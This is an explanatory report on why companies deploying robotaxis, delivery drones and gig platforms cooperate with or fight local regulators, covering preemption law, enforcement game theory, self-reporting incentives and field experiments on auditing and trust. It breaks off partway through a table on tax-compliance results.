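# Why AI Deployers and Local Regulators Cooperate or Fight: Evidence from Robotaxis, Drones and Gig Platforms

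## Who regulates robotaxis, drones and gig platforms, and what cooperation means

Robotaxis are driverless cars for hire, usually in a fleet that one company runs. Delivery drones are small uncrewed aircraft that carry parcels or meals to homes. Gig platforms are apps, such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, that match customers with drivers or couriers and use software to assign the work and set the pay. All of these services run on or above streets that local governments manage. Some of the companies have shared data with city staff and changed their plans at a city's request. Others have sued cities, paid for ballot campaigns or asked a state legislature to take away a city's powers. The same company has sometimes done both in different places.

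A deployer is a company that operates an automated or algorithmically managed service in public, whether or not it built the technology. A local regulator is a city, county or regional body with some power over streets, land use, licences or labour. Both have practical reasons to understand why a deployer cooperates with one local regulator and fights another. The question also matters to governments that oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because those governments have much less history to learn from.

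### Who holds which power

In the United States, federal, state and city governments share control over robotaxis. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles and write most traffic law. Cities manage streets, kerbs and land use. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department of Washington, DC, also lists operating permits among municipal matters, though a city can issue them only if its state allows it.

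This division assumes that the vehicle and the driver are separate, but a robotaxi's driver is software inside the vehicle. The software falls under federal authority as equipment, but it is also subject to state traffic laws, such as the ban on running red lights. The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a model state law from 2019, has a company declare itself the legal driver of its cars, so that the company answers for their traffic violations.

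In July 2026 the Trump administration was also developing federal requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The aims of a national strategy released on 3 September include the first safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The strategy is not binding and does not change the division of authority between federal and state governments, as the lawyer Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. It does link federal and state regulation, because NHTSA may treat a traffic violation as evidence of a defect in the vehicle. State highway officials accept federal control of vehicle design but want states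 and localities to remain the main authorities on the rules of the road, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

Congress could change this division of authority and has tried more than once. The House passed a bill unanimously in 2017, but the Senate version died in 2018, partly because cities, safety advocates and several senators objected to its limits on state and local power. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would override state and local rules that prohibit deployment if the manufacturer prepares a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). It would also stop states and cities from demanding reports that duplicate federal ones, according to *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* from the Eno Center for Transportation, a policy institute. A House panel advanced the bill by 12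 votes to 11 in February, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. By August the House had left it out of its main transport package, and the Eno Center's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described passage as unlikely in the current session.

Drones are regulated more centrally. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at any altitude, even a few metres above a garden. According to the FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023), cities may decide where drones take off and land, apply zoning law, and enforce general laws on trespass, harassment and privacy. A city could probably limit low flights over parks or schools to protect privacy, but a citywide ban for the same reason would very likely be invalid. This is the agency's own account of its powers, and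 courts have the final say, but a city that wants to influence a drone service will usually have to do so by regulating the site the drones fly from.

City governments had long licensed cabs and their drivers, set fares and, in many places, capped the number of taxis when Uber and Lyft began carrying passengers in private cars without taxi licences. The companies argued that the taxi rules did not cover them. State legislatures later created a separate legal category, the transportation network company, and many gave a state agency the power to license these companies. Federal and state law largely determine whether a driver counts as an employee, but a few cities, including New York and Seattle, have set minimum pay for app-based work.

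Other countries divide these powers differently. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the national government authorises self-driving vehicles, but a passenger service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The European Union sets common rules for approving vehicle types, while member states keep control of traffic law and often leave taxi licensing to regions or cities. A 2024 EU directive also sets common rules for platforms that manage workers by algorithm. In China, national ministries set the framework and choose pilot areas, and cities such as Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuhan write local rules and issue permits, often while trying to build their own robotaxi industries.

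### How one government displaces another

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's power to regulate. Federal preemption rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into express, field and conflict preemption.

Express preemption occurs when a statute explicitly displaces other laws. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, overrides state laws related to an air carrier's prices, routes or services. The FAA applies the act to drone companies that hold federal authority to provide interstate transport, so a commercial delivery service may be exempt from a local rule that hobbyists must still follow.

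Field preemption requires no such words. It occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that there is no room for state or local rules. Aviation safety is one such field. In the FAA's view, federal law would preempt a city's own licence for drone pilots even if its requirements were identical to the federal ones.

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a local law if nobody could obey both or if the local law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Newton, Massachusetts, required the owner's permission for drone flights below 400 feet over private land and the city's permission for flights over public land. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet anyway, so the two requirements came close to a ban. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal court held that they obstructed Congress's aim of bringing drones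 into the national airspace.

Lawyers cannot always predict which local rules will survive a preemption challenge. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers, but other times they do not mention this presumption. They can also find that a federal statute implicitly preempts state law that its express preemption clause does not cover, as the Supreme Court did in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) when it blocked car safety claims under state law. A city therefore takes a legal risk when it writes a robotaxi rule near the limit of its powers, and a company takes one when it ignores that rule.

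A state needs much less legal doctrine to overrule a city. American cities get their powers from state constitutions and legislatures, and a legislature can withdraw a power by statute, as those of Texas and Florida have done for robotaxis. Elsewhere, cities' authority over robotaxis is unsettled. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* reports that Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans are trying to write their own ordinances for robotaxis already being tested on their streets. Even a city without power over automated vehicles may have general laws that apply to them. In *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) advises cities to look for such laws and notes that fleets need land for storage and charging, which is subject to zoning.

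### Signs of cooperation and of conflict

In a cooperative relationship, the company shares information and adjusts its behavior without being forced to, and the regulator responds with flexibility. An adversarial relationship involves evasion, refusal to share data, lawsuits, bans, ballot campaigns or appeals to a higher level of government. Outsiders can look for evidence of either.

| Where to look | Cooperative relation | Adversarial relation |
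|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The company briefs city staff and changes the service area, date or fleet size after hearing them | City staff learn of the launch from the press, or from seeing the cars |
| Data | The company hands over trip or incident data beyond what the law requires | The company refuses, delays or goes to court to keep the data secret |
| Emergencies | Fire and police crews have a direct line to the company, which fixes the faults they report | The same faults recur, and the city takes its complaints elsewhere |
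| Disputed rules | The company objects openly and complies meanwhile; the regulator revises the rule as evidence comes in | The company evades the rule, the city bans the service, or one of them sues |
| Other governments | Company and city ask the state for the same change | One asks the state or Congress to overrule the other |

Some of these signs may reflect legal compliance rather than cooperation. California updated its permit rules in April 2026, with new requirements for data reports and for plans on how vehicles interact with emergency crews. Because the law requires those reports, filing them is weak evidence of how a company works with San Francisco or Los Angeles. Training firefighters is better evidence where no law requires it. Robotaxi companies have led such training sessions, though NACTO expects the sessions to become unmanageable once several companies, each with its own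 protocol, work in the same city.

Both companies and cities use venue shifting, the practice of moving a dispute to a court or level of government where one expects to do better. Usually a company turns to the state to escape city regulation. San Francisco leaders also went to a higher level of government in July 2026, when they backed a bill in Congress for national standards on how robotaxis behave around emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Some lawsuits involve other parties. When the Teamsters union sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles over automated trucks in the summer of 2026, the conflict was between organised labour and a state agency, so it would be a mistake to count it as a fight between a deployer and a local regulator.

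### Strict regulators, captured regulators and quiet cities

A company and a regulator can cooperate under demanding rules, as long as the company engages with the rules and the regulator listens. Cooperation therefore differs from permissiveness, which means asking little of companies. In Washington, DC, where automated vehicles may not yet operate without a driver, a bill before the city council would allow commercial service. It would also cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents per mile travelled, with the money going to transit and a fund for workers. At a hearing on 13 July 2026, industry representatives generally supported the bill but objected to the cap and the tax, the Eno Center for Transportation reported. One hearing is weak evidence of a lasting cooperative relation, but it shows that strict rules need not lead to conflict.

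Bill Davis, the president of a Teamsters local in Washington, saw the same bill differently. Axios reported that he described it as technology companies steamrolling a city into changing its laws at the expense of professional drivers. His allegation is close to one of capture, in which a regulator serves the regulated firm's interest instead of the public's. Capture can look like cooperation from outside, because in both cases the meetings are friendly, data may change hands and nobody sues. The regulator's decisions when the company's interests conflict with the public's are better evidence. A regulator that sometimes refuses a permit, publishes unwelcome data or makes the company pay for a cost it has caused is probably not captured. If every adjustment over several years has favoured the company, friendly relations are weak evidence against capture.

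A city may have no public dispute with a robotaxi company because the company behaves well or because the state has left the city little or no authority over it. NACTO finds that city officials have few tools, if any, to steer robotaxi operations and seldom see the data needed to judge their effects. In a city where nobody can refuse a permit or sue over one, a count of lawsuits would rank the city among the most cooperative in the country. Any comparison of cities therefore has to start with what each city had the power to do.

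### Six explanations that could be wrong

The information-sharing explanation starts from the fact that companies know where their vehicles stopped and what went wrong, while cities mostly don't. A regulator without this information has reason to assume the worst and write broad rules, while one with incident details can address the particular fault. If this explanation is right, a city's new restrictions should become narrower and lawsuits rarer after a company starts giving it data it could not get alone. Evidence that relations were already good before the company shared data would count against the explanation, because trust would then have led to the sharing.

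Others put more weight on timing. Early engagement means contacting local officials early enough to change the terms of the launch. If two companies bring similar services to the same city, one after months of negotiation and the other unannounced, this explanation predicts that the one that negotiated will face less opposition two years later. The explanation is wrong if both end up with the same permits and the same opponents.

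A political economist would expect relations between companies and regulators to depend on who gains, who loses and who is organised among drivers, unions, taxi owners, riders and investors, and would not expect data or early meetings to matter much. Some evidence fits this view. Axios reported that unions were beating back robotaxi bills in many states, and that Uber was lobbying for laws requiring networks that mix robotaxis with human drivers, which would keep Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from getting too far ahead. If the view is right, a company that behaves the same way everywhere will meet more resistance where drivers and taxi owners are well organised. Finding no more hostility in those cities than elsewhere would count against this explanation.

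Preemption limits or removes a city's power to regulate a company, and a company that can get what it wants from the state has less reason to bargain with the city. If this explanation is right, companies will voluntarily disclose less to a city after the state withdraws the city's powers. A drop in open conflict wouldn't count against the explanation, because a city without powers has fewer ways to fight. The explanation would be wrong if companies told powerless cities as much as powerful ones. If the SELF DRIVE Act passed, it would offer a natural test, because cities could no longer demand duplicate reports and researchers could see which companies kept sending them.

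A simpler explanation than any of these is that relations depend on how much harm a deployment causes. They may worsen when cars injure people or block fire engines and recover when the cars improve, regardless of what the company discloses or when it first contacted city officials. This explanation fails if the same regulator treats two companies with similar safety records very differently, or if conflict starts before the deployment has caused any harm.

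The other rival explanation is the regulator's enforcement style. Some regulators use an enforcement pyramid, starting with persuasion and escalating to penalties only if the firm does not respond, while others start with fines. If style matters, the same company should disclose more to a regulator who starts with persuasion than to one with equal legal powers who starts with fines. If the company behaves the same way with both, style is not the cause.

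Several of these can be true at once, and they are hard to separate because their causes occur together. A company that visits the mayor a year before launch will often bring data too. A crash causes harm and also shows whether the company reports promptly and truthfully, so a regulator who is angry afterwards may be reacting to the harm or to the reporting.

### Why gig platforms belong in the comparison

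A ride-hailing driver steers the car, but software determines which trips the driver sees, how much those trips pay and, in many cases, whether the driver's account stays open. Gig platforms therefore use automated systems in public while keeping most of the evidence about them on their own servers. A city that wants to know whether a pay formula leaves couriers below the minimum wage depends on the company for the records, much as a fire chief depends on a robotaxi company to explain why a car blocked a fire station entrance.

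The industries also share companies and laws. Waymo offers some of its rides through Uber's app, and at the Washington hearing Uber and Lyft asked for explicit permission to run automated vehicles on their human-driven networks. NACTO expects new robotaxi rules to build on existing law for ride-hailing, taxis and limousines, and it asks cities to check whether their ride-hail licences would already cover a driverless car. Ride-hailing also has a longer record of disputes with cities, going back to the early 2010s, so researchers have been able to compare how relations turned out across many cities.

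Gig platforms and robotaxis put different people at risk, which limits the comparison between them. A platform's algorithm manages workers, who can organise, strike and vote, and much of the conflict is over pay and employment status. A robotaxi has no driver, and its risks fall on passengers, other road users, emergency crews and the drivers whose work it may replace. Findings about how cities responded to Uber therefore apply to robotaxis more reliably when they concern data, timing or legal power than when they depend on drivers who work for the company.

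## What theory predicts about firms and regulators

A company and a regulator can both gain from cooperating and still end up fighting, because each does worst when it cooperates and the other doesn't. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models this problem as a repeated game between a company and an agency. Its examples come from pollution control and workplace safety, but a similar problem arises between a robotaxi company, which knows what its cars did, and a city, which decides how strictly to enforce its rules.

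### A game of compliance and enforcement

In each round, the company chooses whether to comply or evade, and the agency chooses whether to be flexible or strict, without either knowing what the other will do. A strict agency pursues every violation it can find, while a flexible one overlooks trivial violations and lets the company meet a rule's goal by a cheaper method than the one prescribed.

Scholz studied two air pollution cases in California. In one district, the company and the agency agreed on a change to production that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, at a much lower cost. In the other, a legal battle over a similar rule blocked the company's modernisation for several years and ended with expensive equipment that treated only one point in the production process. Even the company and agency that cooperated were wary of each other. The company reported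 its progress in formal letters, which the agency would discuss only unofficially, by phone.

Simple numbers show why cooperation is difficult. In each cell of this table, the company's payoff comes first.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the company and the agency play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The company gets more by evading, whether the agency is flexible (5 instead of 3) or strict (1 instead of 0). The agency has the same reason to be strict, so both get 1 when they could have had 3.

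Repetition can change the result if the company cares enough about the future. A payoff one round away is worth δ times as much to the company as the same payoff today. This discount factor, δ, depends on the company's cost of capital and on the chance that there will be another round.

Suppose the agency stays flexible until the company evades and is then strict forever. A company that always complies gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. One that evades gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

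δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At this threshold, the company's gain of 2 from cheating today equals the present value of losing 2 in every later round. Scholz put the discount factor of an average industrial corporation at about 0.8. A company close to bankruptcy has a much lower discount factor and may cheat even though it understands the consequences.

Permanent punishment gives a blacklisted company no reason to reform. Scholz therefore recommended tit for tat, in which the agency starts flexible and then responds in kind to what the company did in the previous round. But forgiveness makes cheating more tempting, because a company can evade in one round, accept its punishment in the next and start again. With the payoffs in the table, this raises the threshold from one half to two thirds.

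The game supports the information-sharing explanation, but it also shows that better information can make cooperation harder. Scholz treats slow detection as a longer round. If the agency needs two years instead of one to learn what a company did, a discount factor of 0.8 falls to 0.64, which is too low for tit for tat to work with these payoffs. Faster detection can therefore make cooperation possible even if nothing else changes. But in another example, the agency gets better at monitoring compliant companies but not evasive ones, and the minimum discount factor for cooperation rises from 0.67 to 0.92. A robotaxi company that hands over its logs has little reason to keep doing so if it then receives more citations than a rival that kept its logs secret.

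Flexibility instead lowers the threshold. In the same example, it falls from 0.67 to 0.23 when the agency lets cooperative companies use methods that are 10 per cent cheaper. These figures are hypothetical, and Scholz left estimating real ones to later work. But they suggest that a city might gain more cooperation by accepting a cheaper solution than by threatening a larger fine.

### When the company can appeal to the state

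The agency in Scholz's article keeps its powers however badly relations go, but an American city may lose them. The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers and is not from his article.

Suppose that, after the company first evades and the city turns strict, the state legislature takes away the city's powers with probability p. A company free of city regulation earns 4 a round, while one still in conflict with the city earns 1. After evading, the company can therefore expect 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p in each later round. Under the threat of permanent punishment, the threshold becomes

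δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − (1 + 3p)) = 2/(4 − 3p).

The threshold is still 0.5 if preemption never happens. It rises to about 0.62 when p is 0.25 and to 0.8 when p is 0.5, at which point an average industrial corporation would be on the edge of evading. Once p exceeds two thirds, the company expects more from conflict than the 3 per round it gets from cooperating, so it will not keep cooperating however patient it is.

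The threshold depends heavily on whether conflict leads to preemption. If the legislature were just as likely to overrule a city that had no dispute with the company, the threshold would be 1/(2 − p). At p = 0.5 that is 0.67 instead of 0.8, and it stays below 1 unless preemption is certain. Two companies that consider preemption equally likely may therefore behave differently if only one of them thinks a fight would make it more likely.

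Scholz points out that companies may stop cooperating before an expected change that would make cooperation unrewarding. Disclosure to a city could therefore fall while a preemption bill is still in committee, and comparing the months just before and after the law took effect would miss part of the decline.

### What the game leaves out

Scholz treats courts, prosecutors and legislatures as conditions that affect the payoffs but that neither player can change. The preemption example has the same limitation because it treats p as fixed, although in practice companies lobby to raise it and cities to lower it.

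After an election, a new mayor may not feel bound by an understanding that the previous one reached with a company, and a company that expects this has less reason to invest in the relationship. A robotaxi company also deals with fire crews, police, a transport department and usually a state permit office, so one office may punish what another has agreed to overlook.

Injured pedestrians, taxi drivers and residents are not players either, though they can sue or campaign regardless of what the company and the city have agreed. The game can account for them only through the agency's payoffs. In the pollution example, if political support for leniency is worth as much to the agency as removing 26 tons of pollution, the agency does best by being flexible whatever the company does. The company then evades in every round. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture. Observers can distinguish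 it from cooperation by checking whether the company complies, since the agency is flexible in both cases but the company complies only under cooperation.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, also recommend tit for tat, for additional reasons. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He found that the same manager could care mainly about money at some times and about doing the job responsibly at others. Managers who are thinking about money will take advantage of an agency that only persuades. But starting with punishment insults those who meant to comply and teaches an industry to resist.

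Their solution is an enforcement pyramid. The agency starts at the wide base with persuasion, which settles most cases. If persuasion fails, the agency escalates to a warning letter, then civil fines, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. It moves back down when the company reforms. A company at the base cooperates partly because it knows the agency can impose harsher penalties.

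Gradual escalation also removes a reason to stall. If the penalty stays the same while a company negotiates instead of complying, the company saves money every month the talks continue. Under the pyramid, delay brings heavier penalties and more inspections.

Part of the evidence for this theory comes from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, some of which had enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but acknowledge that the data cannot show how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency might also leave its powers unused because the industry has captured it.

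Scholz, like Ayres and Braithwaite, also cites weaker support, a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles held that 20 per cent of companies will comply with any rule, 5 per cent will try to evade it and the other 75 per cent will comply if they expect the evaders to be punished. A Texas Law Review article, *Building Better Compliance*, questions whether these percentages have any basis. The argument for the pyramid works without them, but it still requires a large group of companies whose behaviour depends on enforcement, a claim that researchers have since tested in other industries.

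Many city agencies lack the upper levels of the pyramid. A city in a state that has preempted robotaxi rules may be able to call the company, write to it and issue a few traffic citations. If the company ignores all three, the city has no stronger sanction to use. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that removing the top of the pyramid weakens the base, which implies that persuasion will work less well for these cities.

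Other cities have the harshest sanctions in the pyramid but lack the intermediate ones. A city whose only real power is to refuse or cancel a permit cannot credibly threaten to do so over one blocked driveway. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency with a single drastic sanction often finds it politically impossible to impose, so a very harsh law can result in very little regulation. Staffing is another difficulty. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) ask what the pyramid and tit for tat can offer agencies that cannot easily move inspectors to where the problems are.

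Braithwaite later proposed a "pyramid of networked escalation" for dealing with powerful corporations, in which a weak regulator escalates by bringing in allies. San Francisco's leaders did something similar when they backed a federal bill on how robotaxis behave around emergency crews. The company may see this as the start of a fight, so such appeals are hard to classify as either enforcement or hostility.

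Punishment may also fail if those punished think the rule is wrong. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the strategy depends on a regulator's ability to align the law and the moral views of the regulated community. A ride-hailing company and its drivers might accept a fine for skipping background checks as fair, but resist if fined under rules that protect taxi owners.

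### When it pays to report a violation

An agency can use the pyramid to decide how to respond to violations it knows about, but cities often learn of violations only if the company reports them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a company that cares only about its expected costs will report a violation if and only if the penalty after reporting is no more than the penalty for an unreported violation multiplied by the probability of detection.

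If the full penalty is $1 million and the agency would detect one violation in five, the company reports only if doing so costs it $200,000 or less. If investigators would also wrongly clear the company in a quarter of the cases they examined, the limit falls to $150,000.

Deterrence is unchanged if the penalty for a company that reports its own violation equals the penalty it would expect if it stayed silent. The agency saves money because it no longer has to investigate companies that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell think that real discounts are often too small to achieve this. They add that some companies stay silent because they underestimate the risk of detection, don't know they broke a rule, or have good reason to think nobody will find out.

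The condition suggests that robotaxi companies will report some events much more readily than others. If a car hits a cyclist on a busy street, the regulator will almost certainly find out, so even a modest reduction in the penalty makes reporting worthwhile. The regulator is very unlikely to learn that the software nearly failed to see a cyclist if only the company's logs record it. The company will report such an event only if reporting would do it almost no harm, counting bad publicity and lawsuits as well as fines. A city that wants to hear about near misses may therefore have to promise confidentiality, which would limit what it could tell its residents.

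Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, a company has no reason to report to a city that has no power to penalise it. The full penalty is zero, so even the staff time needed to prepare the data would cost more than the company would accept. The company may still share data to protect its reputation or to keep the city's goodwill in other dealings. Information sharing and preemption are therefore not entirely separate explanations, since a city that loses its power to penalise can also lose access to company data.

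*Profitable Misconduct* (2026) finds that cutting penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. This happens because of how external penalties interact with managers' pay. The manager who would have to sign the report may also have different incentives from the company when deciding whether to report.

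### Who has enough at stake to organise

These models treat the regulator's aims as given, while interest-group theory tries to explain where they come from. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group with a lot to lose often prevails over a much larger one. Every member of a group benefits from successful lobbying whether or not they helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A taxi owner whose licence might lose most of its value will still go to the hearing, unlike a rider who would save a few dollars a month.

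George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors, and that they offer politicians votes and money in return. On this view, a city may oppose a new service to protect the businesses it already regulates, largely regardless of how the company behaved or how safe its cars are.

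James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), distinguished four kinds of politics by whether a policy's benefits and costs each fall on a few people or on many. The table illustrates his categories with examples from city streets.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | A cap on taxi licences, which enriches owners and costs each rider a little |
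| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | A duty on a few robotaxi companies to publish incident data |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Permission for driverless taxis, which companies want and drivers oppose |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | A lower speed limit throughout the city |

Wilson's scheme suggests that a rule on incident data will be hard to adopt without a politician or campaign group to champion it, because the residents who would benefit have little reason to organise and the companies have strong reason to object. A serious crash can quickly produce such a champion. The city's reaction then depends both on the harm and on whether someone was ready to take up the issue, but researchers could easily attribute it to the harm alone.

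Interest-group theory is less useful when both sides are organised, as companies and drivers are in many robotaxi disputes, because it predicts an open fight but not the winner. It can also become circular if researchers infer from the outcome that the winners were better organised. A fair test would measure organisation before the dispute, for example by union membership or the price of a taxi licence.

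### Companies that plan to change the law

In the enforcement game, the company takes the law as given. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies that enter a business knowing that the law is unclear or stands in their way, and plan from the start to change it. Older companies mostly lobbied to protect businesses that were already legal, whereas these "regulatory entrepreneurs" may have no lasting business unless the law changes.

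This does not always involve breaking rules. Google, one of their examples, entered the self-driving car business intending to persuade states to open their roads to driverless cars. Tesla, another example, needed states to change laws that prevented manufacturers from selling cars directly to customers.

Some companies are more aggressive and launch in a legal grey area. They try to become too big to ban before regulators react, then mobilise their customers, as Uber did in New York in 2015. Apps weaken the obstacle Olson described, since a rider who would never attend a hearing may sign a petition while waiting for a car. Barry and Pollman think mobilising customers can help defeat laws that benefit a few at the expense of many, but they warn that companies will use the same power for their own interests. They also note that a credible promise not to enforce a law is worth as much to a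 company as repeal. A city that is flexible about enforcement may therefore have given in to the company.

Whether it pays to break the rules first depends on the business, the laws in question and the company's stage of development. The published version of the article, by Pollman and Barry (2017), picks out companies that are well funded, scalable and highly connected. A simple calculation, again only an illustration, shows why these traits matter. Let V be the value of winning legal approval, a the chance of winning it by asking first and b the chance after launching without permission. Let E be the profit from operating in the meantime and F the expected cost of penalties and legal fees. Launching first pays when

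(b − a) × V + E > F.

If approval is worth $50 million and launching first raises the chance of getting it from 40 to 60 per cent, the launch adds $10 million in expected value. With $2 million in early profits, the company gains if it expects penalties below $12 million. If launching first instead lowers the chance to 30 per cent, the company expects to lose $3 million, even with the early profits and no penalties.

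Ride-hailing fitted the case in which defying regulators is profitable well. Drivers supplied the cars, so a platform could sign up thousands of customers before a city had decided what to do, and those customers made a ban unpopular. Investors could cover the fines, and platforms made fines harder to impose by claiming that taxi laws did not apply to an app.

A robotaxi company usually has to add expensive vehicles one at a time, and police can easily spot a car with nobody at the wheel. A serious crash during an unauthorised launch could also turn the public against the company, which would make b lower than a. The company therefore does better to ask permission from whichever government issues the permits. Where the state issues them, the company has much less reason to ask the city.

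## Experiments on enforcement and trust in other industries

No city has randomly assigned robotaxi companies to gentle or strict treatment, and few cities have enough companies to try. The closest controlled evidence comes from Indian factories and from volunteers who paid taxes in a fictional country. Surveys and records of American and Australian companies add weaker evidence about large firms.

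### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution board. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to report what the plant wants. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that auditors were skipping some measurements.

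Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial. Their sample was 473 small and medium plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them entered a new scheme and the other 240 kept the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
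- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors were 29 percentage points more likely to report compliance than the engineers who checked them. The new scheme reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

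Six months after the last audits, plants in the new scheme polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than plants in the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old scheme, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters.

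The board's penalties probably explain why. When inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. It did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when a plant was more than ten times over the limit, so only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from accurate reports. This qualifies the information-sharing explanation, because truthful data about a robotaxi fleet might not change the company's behaviour if the city could not impose a serious penalty.

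The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who pays the auditor. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubted that higher fees alone would achieve much, since a plant could still pay its auditor on the side. A city that took over hiring a robotaxi company's safety assessor but never checked the assessor's work would be copying only part of the scheme.

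Honest auditors also did not persuade more plants to take part. In the first year, more than a quarter of plants in each group submitted no audit report, even though they could be closed for it. Some said the rule did not apply to them.

### More inspections and better-aimed ones

The same researchers and pollution board ran a second trial alongside the first. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting inspectors choose where to go. Compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

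In a 2014 working paper on the trial, Duflo and colleagues reported that the extra work made these plants more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the board was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those with emissions five times the limit. A city that judged its oversight of robotaxis by the number of citations could similarly overlook a failure to find the most serious violations.

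The random inspections probably achieved little because the board was already sending inspectors where they were most useful. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the finding that random inspections achieved little.

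The result supports giving regulators discretion over whom to inspect. But the Gujarat board had poor information about pollution, and in the model, better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. Discretion can also hide favouritism, though the board generally used its discretion to pursue the worst polluters. A city would need to show that it also focuses on the most serious cases, for example by publishing how it decides which robotaxi incidents to investigate.

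### Trust with and without power

In the Gujarat trials, plants responded to the risk of a penalty. Tax researchers have tested whether trust in an authority also matters, and whether trust works when the authority is weak. Wahl, Kastlunger and Kirchler (2010), in *Trust in Authorities and Power to Enforce Tax Compliance*, randomly gave participants one of four descriptions of a fictional country called Varosia. The government was either trustworthy or both corrupt and unhelpful, and the tax office was either good or bad at catching evaders.

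In the first experiment, 120 students decided how much tax to pay in each of 20 rounds. They earned 3,500 units a round and owed 1,400. The chance of an audit was 10 per cent in all four versions, and anyone caught paid the missing tax plus an equal fine. Evading one unit therefore gained a participant 0.8 units on average, so someone who cared only about money would have paid nothing. In the second experiment, 127 self-employed taxpayers read the same descriptions online and rated how they would behave on a scale from 1 to 7.

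| Description of the authority | Share of tax owed that students paid | Taxpayers' intention to pay | Taxpayers' willingness to cheat when detection was unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy and weak | 47% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Trustworthy and weak | 51% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Untrustworthy and powerful | 57% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
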